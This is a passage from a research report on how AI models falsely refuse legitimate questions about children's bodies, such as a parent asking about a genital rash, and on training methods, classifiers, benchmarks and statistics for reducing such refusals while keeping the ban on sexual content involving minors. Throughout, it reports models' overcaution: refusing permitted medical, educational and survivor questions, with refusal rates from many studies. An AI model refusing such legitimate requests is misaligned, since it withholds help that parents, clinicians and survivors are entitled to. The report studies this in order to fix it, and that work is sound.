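In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) deliberately created shortcuts of this kind. They trained a small open model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with an explanation of the harm. In five further versions, they put a stock refusal before the explanation only when the request contained one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). They then asked each version 50 harmless questions about each word.

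In the "shoot" version, the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, while the other four versions still answered at least 88%. The results for the other words are weaker. The drop for "kill" was three questions out of 50. Answers to "money" questions fell from 60% to 36%, but they also fell to 42% in the versions that targeted other words, so targeting "money" explains only a small part of the drop.

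Shortcuts can extend beyond single words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. One model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Adding general helpful examples to the training lowered the figure only to 71%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is crude, but miscounting is unlikely to explain a change this large.

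To explain why models refuse harmless requests, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated how much a training step on one request changes the model's response to another. The effect between harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them stayed strong throughout training. Training the model to refuse a harmful request therefore also made it more likely to refuse similar harmless ones.

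None of these experiments used questions about children's bodies. The mechanism probably applies to such questions too, because a parent's question about a rash uses some of the same words as some requests that a model must refuse.

### Rule-based rewards

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each and learns to write ones that score higher. The scores traditionally come from a reward model, which learns from people's rankings of answers. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that their first model trained on human safety rankings refused every legitimate request in their test set. Only a third of the legitimate requests in the ranking data included a refusal as a bad answer, so the data rewarded refusals far more often than they penalised them.

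The team's alternative was to score answers against written rules:

1. Policy staff decide which kinds of request the model should answer and which it should refuse.
2. Researchers break good and bad behaviour into statements that are either true or false, such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer judges the user".
3. A second model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given answer.
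4. A program gives each statement a weight, chosen so that better answers score higher than worse ones.
5. The weighted total is added to the ordinary helpfulness score, and the model trains on the sum.

The total reward is R = H + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where H is the helpfulness score, each p is mainly the grader's probability for one statement, and each w is the weight on the matching p.

For the rash, the training example is the parent's question, labelled as one the model should answer. A refusal loses points, and so does a lecture about discussing children's genitals online. A full medical answer scores highest, and it includes the signs that call for a doctor, such as fever, blisters or a rash that keeps spreading.

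Members of the research team compared three versions of a large model without knowing which was which:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Legitimate requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety rankings, after correction | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards cut false refusals from about 15% to 3%, but unsafe answers rose from zero to 2.7%. That trade-off may be good for a question about shoplifting but would be bad for the core child-safety prohibition, where even a few unsafe answers are serious.

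The method also depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader judged about 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%. Models trained with larger graders refused fewer legitimate requests. A grader that reacts to keywords would train the model to do the same.

### Deliberative alignment

Rule-based rewards train a model on scores without giving it the rules used to produce them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering.

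*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of training that comes before reinforcement learning. Developers attach the relevant policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a judge model that also has the policy filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the requests and train a new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it.

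For the parent's question about the rash, the attached policy would be the clause on sexual content involving minors. The recorded reasoning might be that the parent is describing a symptom and that advice on treating it wouldn't sexualise the child, so the clause doesn't apply. The training example contains the question, this reasoning and the medical answer. Reinforcement learning can then reward the model for answering new questions safely and usefully.

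This gives the model a reason it can apply to other cases, such as a question about early puberty. But the policy limits how good the reasoning can be. OpenAI's clause doesn't mention medicine, so a model might look for a medical exception, find none and refuse.

OpenAI says the method made its reasoning models safer than their predecessors in several respects, but acknowledges that the method doesn't fully prevent a model from learning the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might write a sensible explanation about sexualisation while its decision still depends partly on the word "genital".

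### Safe-completion training

OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o1 and o3 models, but still taught them to choose between answering and refusing. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, Yuan and colleagues changed the training rewards so that the model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out risky detail, and a refusal with a reason and a suggested alternative.

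During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is the product, r = h × s. With invented scores, the parent's question might produce these rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only a suggestion to see a doctor | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
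| Causes, skin care and warning signs | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The same full answer, misjudged by the safety grader | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A system that only checks for unsafe content would give the false refusal in the second row the highest score. The last row shows that the method can still teach false refusals if the safety grader mistakes clinical language for sexual language.

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores suits an absolute ban better than adding them. An answer with a safety score of zero then gets no reward however helpful it is, whereas under rule-based rewards a high helpfulness score could in principle make up for a safety penalty. Yuan and colleagues give minor violations partial safety scores, but any violation of the core prohibition should score zero. A limited answer does not work there either, because no outline or toned-down version of sexual content involving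 a child is acceptable.

To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared answers to questions about illicit behaviour and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, though those two models also differed in other ways.

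The method's one setback was on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, where automated grading found the safe-completion model slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly less severe, but that helps little when a rule allows no failures.

### Training on FalseReject

A model also needs to train on legitimate requests that look alarming, which are rare in ordinary training data. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides 16,000 such queries in 44 categories, including medical advice and crimes against children.

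The researchers started by extracting people, objects and ideas from existing sets of harmful prompts. One AI model used these to write harmless queries that looked unsafe, and another judged whether they actually were unsafe. The researchers kept a query only if at least one of four test models refused it and a final check found it harmless. People then reviewed the 1,100 queries set aside for testing.

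For each training query, a model wrote an answer that distinguished the safe and unsafe readings of the query, responded to the safe one in full, explained any concern about the unsafe one, and ended with a short summary. The new model then learned to imitate these answers through supervised training, without a separate reward.

The researchers trained Llama-3 8B, a small open model, on 1,300 of these examples and 12,000 general ones. The model gave useful answers to 99% of FalseReject's test queries, compared with 57% after training on general examples alone. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmless queries, the share rose from 45% to 65%. The OR-Bench result is a better guide to how the model would handle new questions, because the same process produced FalseReject's training and test queries. On all four tests of harmful requests, the model did at least as well as it had with general examples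 alone.

The four-part answer is a poor fit for a worried parent's question about a rash, because it would begin by saying that the question has a safe and an unsafe reading and later explain the unsafe one. The parent might reasonably take this as an accusation. A better training example would keep only the full medical answer and the advice on when to see a doctor. FalseReject's scoring wouldn't distinguish between the two responses, because it counts a cautious partial answer as a success.

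Developers also shouldn't copy FalseReject's method of making queries look as unsafe as possible. In child safety, that would push the queries towards prohibited text. It's unnecessary too, since parents, nurses and teachers already ask plenty of plain questions that a model may wrongly refuse.

### Newer training methods

In 2026, Kim and Kim tried to stop the shortcut from forming by removing the stock refusal from their training examples and keeping only the explanation of the harm. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, the share answered rose from 39% to 71%. Unsafe answers stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests but rose from 2% to 6% on another. Explanations that named the specific harm raised the XSTest figure to 80%, with unsafe answers at 4% and 5% on the two harmful sets.

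This kind of training doesn't include the parent's question, but still helps the model answer it because the examples of prohibited requests explain that they sexualise a child. That explanation gives the model a better basis for judgement than vocabulary. A person who asks for prohibited content should still get a clear refusal. In one of Kim and Kim's variants, the model explained the harm first and refused at the end. That variant answered 60% of the XSTest questions and had unsafe-answer rates of 2% and 4%, which makes it a more suitable starting point for the core prohibition.

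Xue and colleagues instead trained models to answer the harmless versions of harmful requests. The rash question, paired with a full medical answer, could be one such example. One model refused almost 100% of a hard set of harmless questions after training on about 22,000 general examples, but only 59% after training on 248 of these harmless versions. However, its rate of unsafe answers on three tests rose from between 0% and 1.4% to between 2% and 8%.

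Lu and colleagues add a stage before the usual safety training. They give the model harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and adjust its internal representations to separate the two groups. The rash question would go in the harmless group, without an answer, and this stage would reward the model for representing it more like other harmless questions than like prohibited requests. The model would have to learn to give the medical answer in the later training.

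For one model, this extra stage raised the share of OR-Bench questions answered from 34% to 71%, while safe responses to harmful requests fell from 95% to 94%. It also made general answers slightly worse, as an AI judge preferred them to the original model's 46% of the time. Adding the lookalikes to the ordinary training data instead raised the share answered to 53% with no loss of safety. A developer who puts the prohibition first might therefore choose this simpler method and accept more false refusals.

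### Classifiers that read a written policy

Companies also use separate classifiers to check what users ask and what the model writes. A conventional classifier learns the rule from thousands of labelled examples, not from the policy itself, so a company has to relabel examples and retrain it to change the rule.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely available models that read the developer's policy each time they classify a piece of text. The models return a decision with their reasoning.

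Suppose a parenting forum gives a classifier a policy that flags any description of a child's genitals. The classifier should then flag a parent's question about a genital rash. If the forum adds an exception for clinical or educational descriptions that don't sexualise a child, the same classifier should allow the question without retraining. Text that sexualises a child still breaks the rule, even if it uses medical words.

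OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' decisions. A training example for the rash would contain the policy, the parent's question and an expert's label of "allowed". A good output would give the same label and a reason that refers to the clinical exception. The chatbot would still have to provide the medical advice.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often the models applied several policies correctly at once:

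| Model | Every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |

These figures understate how accurately the models apply each policy, because one wrong label makes the whole result count as wrong. A classifier that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only about 48% of the time. On an older moderation test, both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on F1. F1 combines the share of violations that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, so it doesn't show how many legitimate posts the classifier would flag.

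OpenAI warns that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these models. The models' written reasoning can also include invented content, such as rules that aren't in the policy, so a moderator should check it against the policy before relying on it. The models read only text, so they can't judge a photograph of the rash.

The smaller model runs on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed, so a modest organisation could use it. Checking everything this way at a larger scale takes a lot of computing power, and in some launches OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total to safety reasoning. In some areas, it reduces the load by using small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant text for Safety Reasoner to examine. A crude first filter does little harm to the parent if it only triggers a more careful reading,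 but much more if the company blocks the question straight away.

### Training without prohibited examples

Several of these methods rely on examples of what the model must not write. Mu and colleagues, for instance, had a model write several answers to each request it should refuse. One answer included the disallowed content, so that the scoring system could learn to rank that answer last. Developers can't do this for sexual content involving minors, because they would be producing the prohibited material. The law adds further limits. OpenAI, for example, cites a US ban on testing models even with simulated CSAM.

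Much of the training doesn't need a prohibited answer. A refusal example needs only a request, which can be brief and abstract, and a refusal. Transformations such as translation are harder, because the user's text may itself be prohibited. A developer can replace that text with a neutral description, such as "a passage that sexualises a child", but a model trained on descriptions may be less reliable at recognising actual passages.

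Written policy can partly make up for a shortage of training examples, since deliberative alignment and policy-reading classifiers both let a developer state a rule without illustrating it. OpenAI says that policy-reading classifiers do especially well when developers lack examples. But the most accurate conventional classifiers need large labelled datasets, which developers will find hardest to assemble for this subject.

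Legitimate examples are much easier to find than harmful ones. Developers can write thousands of questions about rashes, periods and consent, and ask paediatricians and teachers to check the answers. But training only on these could teach the model to answer any request that uses medical vocabulary, so developers also need abstract examples of requests that use similar words but that the model must refuse.

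Specialist organisations that may lawfully handle abuse material can train a classifier themselves and give the developer only the finished tool, as Thorn does with the image classifier that OpenAI uses. They can also review difficult items and give the developer only abstract labels, such as "clinical" or "sexualises a child". The developer can't check these labels directly, so a second specialist should independently label a sample.

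The shortage of examples also limits what anyone can conclude from the published results. The only separate child-safety figures here come from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, which isn't its intended use. In difficult conversations from the category on sexual content and minors, 94.5% of the larger model's answers and 96.7% of the smaller model's complied with OpenAI's policy. These figures measure how often the models' answers broke the policy in conversation, but not how accurately the models classify text or how often they would refuse a parent.

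The other results come from different topics or from totals that combine many topics. Mu and colleagues' example policy covers sexual content involving minors, and FalseReject has a category for crimes against children, but neither study reports separate results for these topics. Yuan and colleagues tested questions about wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. Models probably take the same kinds of shortcut with questions about children's bodies, but the percentages may differ. Developers could measure these false refusals directly, because a parent's question about a rash is lawful to write, store and give to a model.

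## How can false refusals be counted, and how can their harm be weighed?

Testers count false refusals by giving a model many legitimate requests and recording how it responds to each. Researchers have built several large tests of this kind since 2023. But XSTest, OR-Bench, OVERT and DUAL-Bench, four of the main ones, have no category for medical, educational, artistic or testimonial requests about children. A model could therefore do well on all four and still refuse to answer a parent who asks about a child's rash.

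### Writing the questions

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word harmlessly, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. Others ask for definitions, historical facts or the private details of fictional characters. The team then changed the safe questions as little as possible to produce 200 that a model should refuse. Without these unsafe counterparts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

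*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) automated the writing and filtering of test prompts. An AI model wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each into five versions meant to look harmful without being harmful. After other models filtered the results, the benchmark contained 80,000 prompts that a model should answer and about 600 that it should refuse.

Child-safety testers shouldn't copy this method, because its first step would produce prohibited requests. They can start instead with questions people need answered. Paediatric nurses could list the questions parents ask on advice lines, and teachers, museum educators and survivors' organisations could list those that come up in their own work. A few hundred of these questions, with identifying details removed, would be more useful than thousands of machine-written ones.

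The way testers select questions can greatly change the measured refusal rate. Cui and colleagues also made a hard set of about 1,000 prompts, each of which at least three leading models had refused. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model that was one of those used to choose the hard prompts, refused 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard set. A hard set is useful for finding faults, but testers need a sample of ordinary questions to measure how often a model refuses ordinary parents.

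### Checking that the questions are legitimate

Three AI models voted on whether each OR-Bench prompt was safe. In a check against majority labels, their joint verdict was right 93% of the time, compared with 94% for a human expert, but the models passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful, or about 1,450 of the 80,000 in OR-Bench, though they think the true number is lower.

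Labeling errors may be tolerable in a general benchmark, but not in one about children. If a prohibited request is mislabeled "legitimate", the test counts a correct refusal as a mistake. A developer who trains the model to improve its score will then be training it to break the core prohibition. People should therefore check every item.

Reviewers also need to know the subject. In the OR-Bench check, the AI models labelled prompts more accurately than any of three human workers, probably because some prompts required knowledge the workers lacked. This supports using better-qualified people rather than leaving the job to machines. The benchmark's experts were its authors and other researchers who knew the guidelines well. They may judge a question about shoplifting well, but a paediatrician is better placed to decide what a parent needs to know about a rash.

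Teachers can judge whether a lesson suits a particular age. Survivors can point out when a reply that looks polite to an engineer reads as an accusation. At least two qualified people should label each item independently, and testers should set aside any item the labelers can't agree on, since refusing it isn't clearly a mistake. Survivors should be paid and free to skip any item, and they don't need to see abusive material to give their views on ordinary requests for help.

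### Judging the answers

Röttger and colleagues sorted responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Two people labelled each response, and they agreed on 94% to 98% of them, depending on the model. But the researchers counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant it was. A child-safety test needs another class for answers with no useful content:

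| Class | Reply to a parent's question about a rash | Is it a false refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Likely causes, skin care and signs that call for a doctor | No |
| Partial answer | Some of this, with something left out | Yes, if a clinician thinks the gap makes it useless |
| Empty answer | General remarks about hygiene and advice to see a professional | Yes |
| Refusal | The model declines, or a filter blocks the reply | Yes |

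A count of false refusals should include blocked replies, which are easy to overlook because they contain no text to judge. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that safety filters blocked about 2% of the requests. They reasonably excluded the blocked requests from their analysis of how models word refusals.

The choice of which response classes count as refusals can affect the measured rate more than any difference between judges. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research, reports an overall refusal rate of 30.2% if only clear refusals count. Including partial answers and missing responses raises the rate to 47.3%. Some of the prompts involve research that could be misused, so neither figure is a false-refusal rate.

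Large tests need automated judges, which make mistakes. The simplest method searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". In XSTest, this method counted 13.2% of GPT-4's answers to safe questions as refusals, while people counted 8.4%, including partial refusals. One answer it miscounted explained how to dispose of a dead hamster, but began by saying sorry for the loss. A reply to a worried parent could easily begin the same way and be miscounted too.

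When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, it missed most partial refusals. People found them in 21.6% of the responses from Meta's Llama 2, but GPT-4 found them in only 5.6%. Newer judges are better, though they still have trouble recognising useful help. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 agreed with people 95% of the time on whether a model had complied, but 83% of the time on whether a refusal had provided a substantive alternative.

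A model used as a judge can also refuse to classify a response. GPT-4 declined to classify 11 XSTest responses because their content was so unsafe, and the judge in the 2026 study declined about 0.5% of the time. Survivors' testimony could lead to the same kind of refusal, and dropping those items would remove some of the cases that most need checking.

Testers can correct for a judge's errors if they measure them against human labels. Suppose a model falsely refuses 3% of questions, and the judge catches 95% of the refusals but also mistakes 2% of good answers for refusals. The judge will report a rate of 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 4.8%. The correction is:

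true rate = (reported rate − judge's false positive rate) ÷ (share of refusals caught − judge's false positive rate)

This gives (0.048 − 0.02) ÷ (0.95 − 0.02), which is 3% again. About two in five of the reported refusals were good answers. Image scanning has the same problem, because the events it detects are also rare. A test of 200 questions would produce only about ten reported refusals, so a person can read all of them and a sample of the other answers.

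### What the scores show so far

XSTest is now mainly of historical interest because newer models can answer nearly all its questions. In 2023, Llama 2, running with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of them (6.4%), including 13 about fictional characters' private details. It refused 52% of the questions of that type.

OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that the ones that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. A low rate of false refusals is therefore poor evidence of good judgement unless the tester also reports how often the model answers prompts it should refuse. On the hard set, GPT-4o refused none of the legitimate prompts in the sexual category, but it answered 46.8% of the sexual prompts it should have refused.

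Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page publishes individual responses from 26 models, none newer than 2024. It uses 150 prompts that a model should answer and 150 that it should refuse, and combines the results into one score. A model that refused everything would score 0.5, and so would one that answered everything. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B both scored 0.5. Anyone choosing a model therefore needs to see the results for each kind of prompt separately.

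*RefusalBench* has much newer results, from May 2026, and the models still differ widely. On identical biology prompts, the rate of clear refusals ranged from 0.6% for three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written as legitimate research requests. These results don't show how the same models treat questions about children, but they do show that false refusals have not disappeared as models improved.

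A test of the underlying model may also be a poor guide to how the product people use behaves. Adding a short safety instruction to a small model from the French company Mistral raised its rate of full refusals on XSTest's safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. A hospital that adds its own instructions to a chatbot should therefore test it with those instructions in place.

### Images that contain text

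Models that read images create another problem, because a legitimate request can come with alarming material. A teacher might upload a screenshot of a message a pupil received and ask what kind of message it is.

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) ran a similar test on 18 models. They turned 1,200 harmful instructions, 100 in each of 12 categories, into pictures of text, and made a harmless version of each by replacing the dangerous words. They also made five altered versions of every picture, for example by rotating it, shrinking the type or translating the text into Chinese, for a total of 14,400 images. The request was always to describe the image.

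Child sexual exploitation and self-harm affected refusal more than any other category. OpenAI's GPT-5 models refused to describe 7% of the images in the first category and 25% in the second, but almost none in neutral categories such as privacy. The older GPT-4.1 refused 70% of harmful-text images across all categories.

Not all of these refusals were mistakes. A model that copies out a prohibited request may spread it, and Ren and colleagues accept that refusal can be a valid choice. They prefer a "safe completion", in which the model describes the image in general terms and warns about its content without repeating the harmful text. The teacher needs this kind of response, but the best model, GPT-5 Nano, gave one for only 12.9% of the harmful images.

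The harmless versions are a weak test of how a model treats legitimate material, because replacing the dangerous words can change the subject altogether, such as from a bomb to a cake. GPT-5 described all of these harmless images, but its response to a picture of a cake recipe doesn't show how it would treat a photographed page from a clinic's leaflet on abuse.

Ren and colleagues also suggest that a model used in childhood education should refuse any content related to child abuse. That rule would block lessons that teach children how to report abuse. A better rule for schools would block sexualised content and allow age-appropriate explanations of unwanted touching.

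### Image generators

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether image generators refuse harmless requests. They used AI to write 4,600 benign prompts in nine categories and 1,785 harmful ones. People checked 100 labels in each category and found that at least 92% of the prompts the AI had labelled benign were benign. The researchers then used another model to select prompts likely to be refused, so the refusal rates are higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

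These are the results for the sexual-content category:

| Image generator | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's developer service | 34% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Stable Diffusion accepted most of the harmful prompts, so its low rate of false refusals is not an achievement. DALL-E 3 refused nearly all of them, with about half as many false refusals as Imagen 3. These are all older systems, so the comparison is better evidence of what is possible than of how current products behave.

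Comparing matched pairs also revealed a fault that separate averages could have hidden. In the illegal activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the benign prompts but only 58.4% of their harmful counterparts, so its filter can't be separating dangerous requests from safe ones very well.

A child-safety version of OVERT would need a narrower definition of a legitimate request. Testers shouldn't count refusals to generate realistic nude images of minors as failures. They could instead request images of clothed pupils in a classroom or a cover for a leaflet about a children's helpline.

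### What the categories leave out

None of the four benchmarks was designed to measure false refusals of legitimate material about children:

| Benchmark | Legitimate items | Harmful items | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | None; a few general questions ask for definitions |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | about 600 | "Sexual", defined to exclude sex education and wellness |
| OVERT | 4,600 | 1,785 | "Sexual content", with the same exclusion |
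| DUAL-Bench | 1,200 harmless texts | 1,200 harmful texts | Child sexual exploitation |

Individual test questions may still touch on the subject, such as XSTest's question about what child abuse is, but a handful of them can't produce a reliable false-refusal rate. FalseReject reports no separate result for crimes against children. KIDBench comes closer, but its questions about sexual topics wouldn't test whether a model helps a paediatrician or an adult survivor.

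OR-Bench and OVERT exclude sex education from their definitions of sexual content, which makes sense because sex education isn't meant to arouse anyone. But it is a mistake for a company to treat a good score in that category as evidence that its model handles sex education well.

Results on the prohibition can be similarly misleading, because a model that refused every question mentioning a child could match gpt-oss-safeguard's scores for complying with policy on sexual content and minors. A system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, should report any such score alongside the false-refusal rate on legitimate questions about children, not just an average rate for benign requests on all subjects.

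### How much 200 questions can show

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 paediatric questions and it refuses six. The refusal rate is 3%, but another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.03, n is the number of questions, 200, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the tester can't claim that this model is better than one that refused eight out of 200.

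Now suppose that 180 of the questions were about subjects such as fever, sleep and vaccines, while 20 were about genital symptoms, and that all six refusals came from the 20:

| Subject | Questions | Refused | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General child health | 180 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 2.1% |
| Genital symptoms | 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| All questions | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |

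Parents asking about a cough are almost never refused, while parents asking about a genital rash may be refused nearly one time in three, so the 3% average describes neither group. Adding more questions about coughs would lower the average further without helping the parents who ask about a genital rash.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, had a similar pattern in OR-Bench. It refused 5.2% of all 80,000 safe prompts but 53.6% of those in the sexual category. The scoring method, a search for stock refusal phrases, may explain part of the second figure. On the hard set, which should normally produce more refusals, GPT-4 judged the responses instead, and the same model refused only 15.1% of the sexual prompts.

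Even a small group needs enough questions to estimate its own false refusal rate. If a model refuses none of 25 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that rate still extends to about 13%. Measuring a rate of around 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 questions. Ten rewordings of the same question don't count as ten independent questions, because a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others.

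The interval also covers only chance variation in which questions the tester chose. It doesn't account for bad labels, judge errors or empty answers. If 14 of the remaining 194 answers contained nothing useful, the false-refusal rate would be 10%, well outside the original interval.

### Other languages

XSTest consists of short questions in English, and its results may not carry over to other languages because the same model can treat harmful content differently in each. In DUAL-Bench, GPT-5 Nano directly described 86% of the English images containing harmful text but only 62% of those translated into Chinese. It could read harmless text equally well in both languages, so the difference probably came from how it handled the harmful content. Giving fewer direct descriptions may have been safer in that test.

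Translation can also change how a legitimate question sounds. An ordinary family word for a body part may become a vulgar one or a technical term that no parent would use. Clinicians and parents who speak each language should write its test questions from scratch, and testers should publish a separate false-refusal rate for each language.

### From refusals to harm

Röttger and colleagues write that exaggerated safety "does not obviously cause harm itself", and that some of it may be acceptable if it makes a model much safer. This is fair for a question about a fictional spy's password, but much less so for one about child health. A parent who is refused a list of warning signs may wait until Monday to see a doctor when the child needs one on Saturday. Other parents find the same advice on a hospital website within a minute.

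The benchmarks count either outcome as one refused question. They don't track what happens to people after a refusal, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs.

Distress and stigma depend partly on how the model refuses. In Li and colleagues' study, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the request being harmful or improper. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% by early 2026. The study's prompts were harmful, so a firm tone was often appropriate. If a model wrongly refuses a survivor in the same tone, the refusal implies that the survivor did something improper by asking.

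Li and colleagues didn't measure how users reacted, but they cite earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than responses that explained or redirected. One practitioner interviewed by Cha and colleagues feared that a child who was refused would never ask again.

Losing an account usually follows a wrongful flag, not a refusal, and it can do far more harm, as it did to the father in San Francisco. A company should count these cases separately, since one could outweigh hundreds of refused questions about lesson plans.

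### A way to weigh the harm

A company could use a simple formula to decide which false refusals to fix first. For each group of users:

harm = requests per month × false-refusal rate × severity × difficulty of finding help elsewhere

Severity could run from 1 for a minor inconvenience to 10 for a serious danger. Difficulty could run from 0.1, when a good alternative is a quick search away, to 1, when there is none. All the numbers in this example are invented:

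| Group | Requests | False-refusal rate | People refused | Severity | Difficulty | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers planning lessons | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Parents asking about genital symptoms | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 5 | 0.3 | 450 |
| Students writing about art | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Survivors asking how to report abuse | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 8 | 0.6 | 480 |

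For simplicity, the table assumes each person makes one request. A raw count would rank teachers first and survivors last, but the weighted score ranks survivors first, with parents close behind.

The weights are guesses, and changing the severity for survivors from 8 to 7 would lower their score to 420 and put parents first. The company should therefore publish the weights, show how the ranking changes when they vary, and treat close scores as ties. A simple count also involves a judgement, because it gives a refused art essay the same weight as a refused request for help with abuse.

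The formula could also give too little weight to a small group. If only 50 survivors a month used the product, their score would fall to 24 even though each faced the same harm. A maximum false-refusal rate for every group would protect them, provided the company tests enough questions to know whether it has met the limit.

The harm score can fall because people stop asking. If refusals drive half the survivors away, the number of requests and the harm score both fall by half, and the company would appear to have improved. To correct for this, it could use the number of requests from before the refusals began, or ask survivors' organisations whether people have given up on the product.

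Companies may also choose weights that make their results look better. Clinicians, teachers and survivors should set the severity scores instead, before they see the refusal rates. They won't always agree, so the published score can include the range of their answers.

The most serious objection is that someone could use the total to argue for weakening the core prohibition, claiming that enough inconvenience to teachers outweighs a failure to block prohibited content. The formula should never be used for that. Its scores compare false refusals only with one another, and a change that lowers them but makes the model more likely to produce sexual content involving minors is unacceptable.

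## How can false refusals be reduced without weakening the prohibition?

A developer can reduce false refusals by making a model less cautious or by making it better at telling legitimate requests from prohibited ones. Either change helps a parent who asks about a child's rash, but a less cautious model also answers more prohibited requests. A developer who measures only false refusals can't tell which change has happened.

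### Thresholds and discrimination

Suppose a filter scores each request for how likely it is to break the core prohibition, and the system refuses everything above a threshold. This table gives invented error rates for an old filter and a better one:

| Threshold | Old filter: legitimate requests refused | Old filter: prohibited requests missed | Better filter: legitimate requests refused | Better filter: prohibited requests missed |
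|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16% | 0.1% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| Middle | 7% | 0.6% | 7% | 0.02% |
| Lenient | 2% | 2.3% | 2% | 0.1% |

Changing the old filter's threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Moving it from strict to lenient cuts false refusals from 16% to 2% but raises misses from 0.1% to 2.3%.

The better filter's curve is closer to zero on both axes. A company that switches from the old filter's strict setting to the better filter's lenient setting gets the same cut in false refusals without more misses. If it chooses the better filter's middle setting, both false refusals and misses fall.

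Training and instructions can shift a language model's threshold for refusing, although no single setting controls it. Telling a model to be less suspicious may reduce false refusals only by allowing more unsafe answers. Training it on legitimate requests that resemble prohibited ones, or letting a filter read the rest of the conversation, can reduce false refusals without that tradeoff. Many changes do some of each. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, reduced false refusals but led to some unsafe answers, so the results alone don't show whether the model got better at telling requests apart or only became more permissive.

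### A release test with two conditions

A company should release a new version only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It falsely refuses fewer legitimate requests than the current version.
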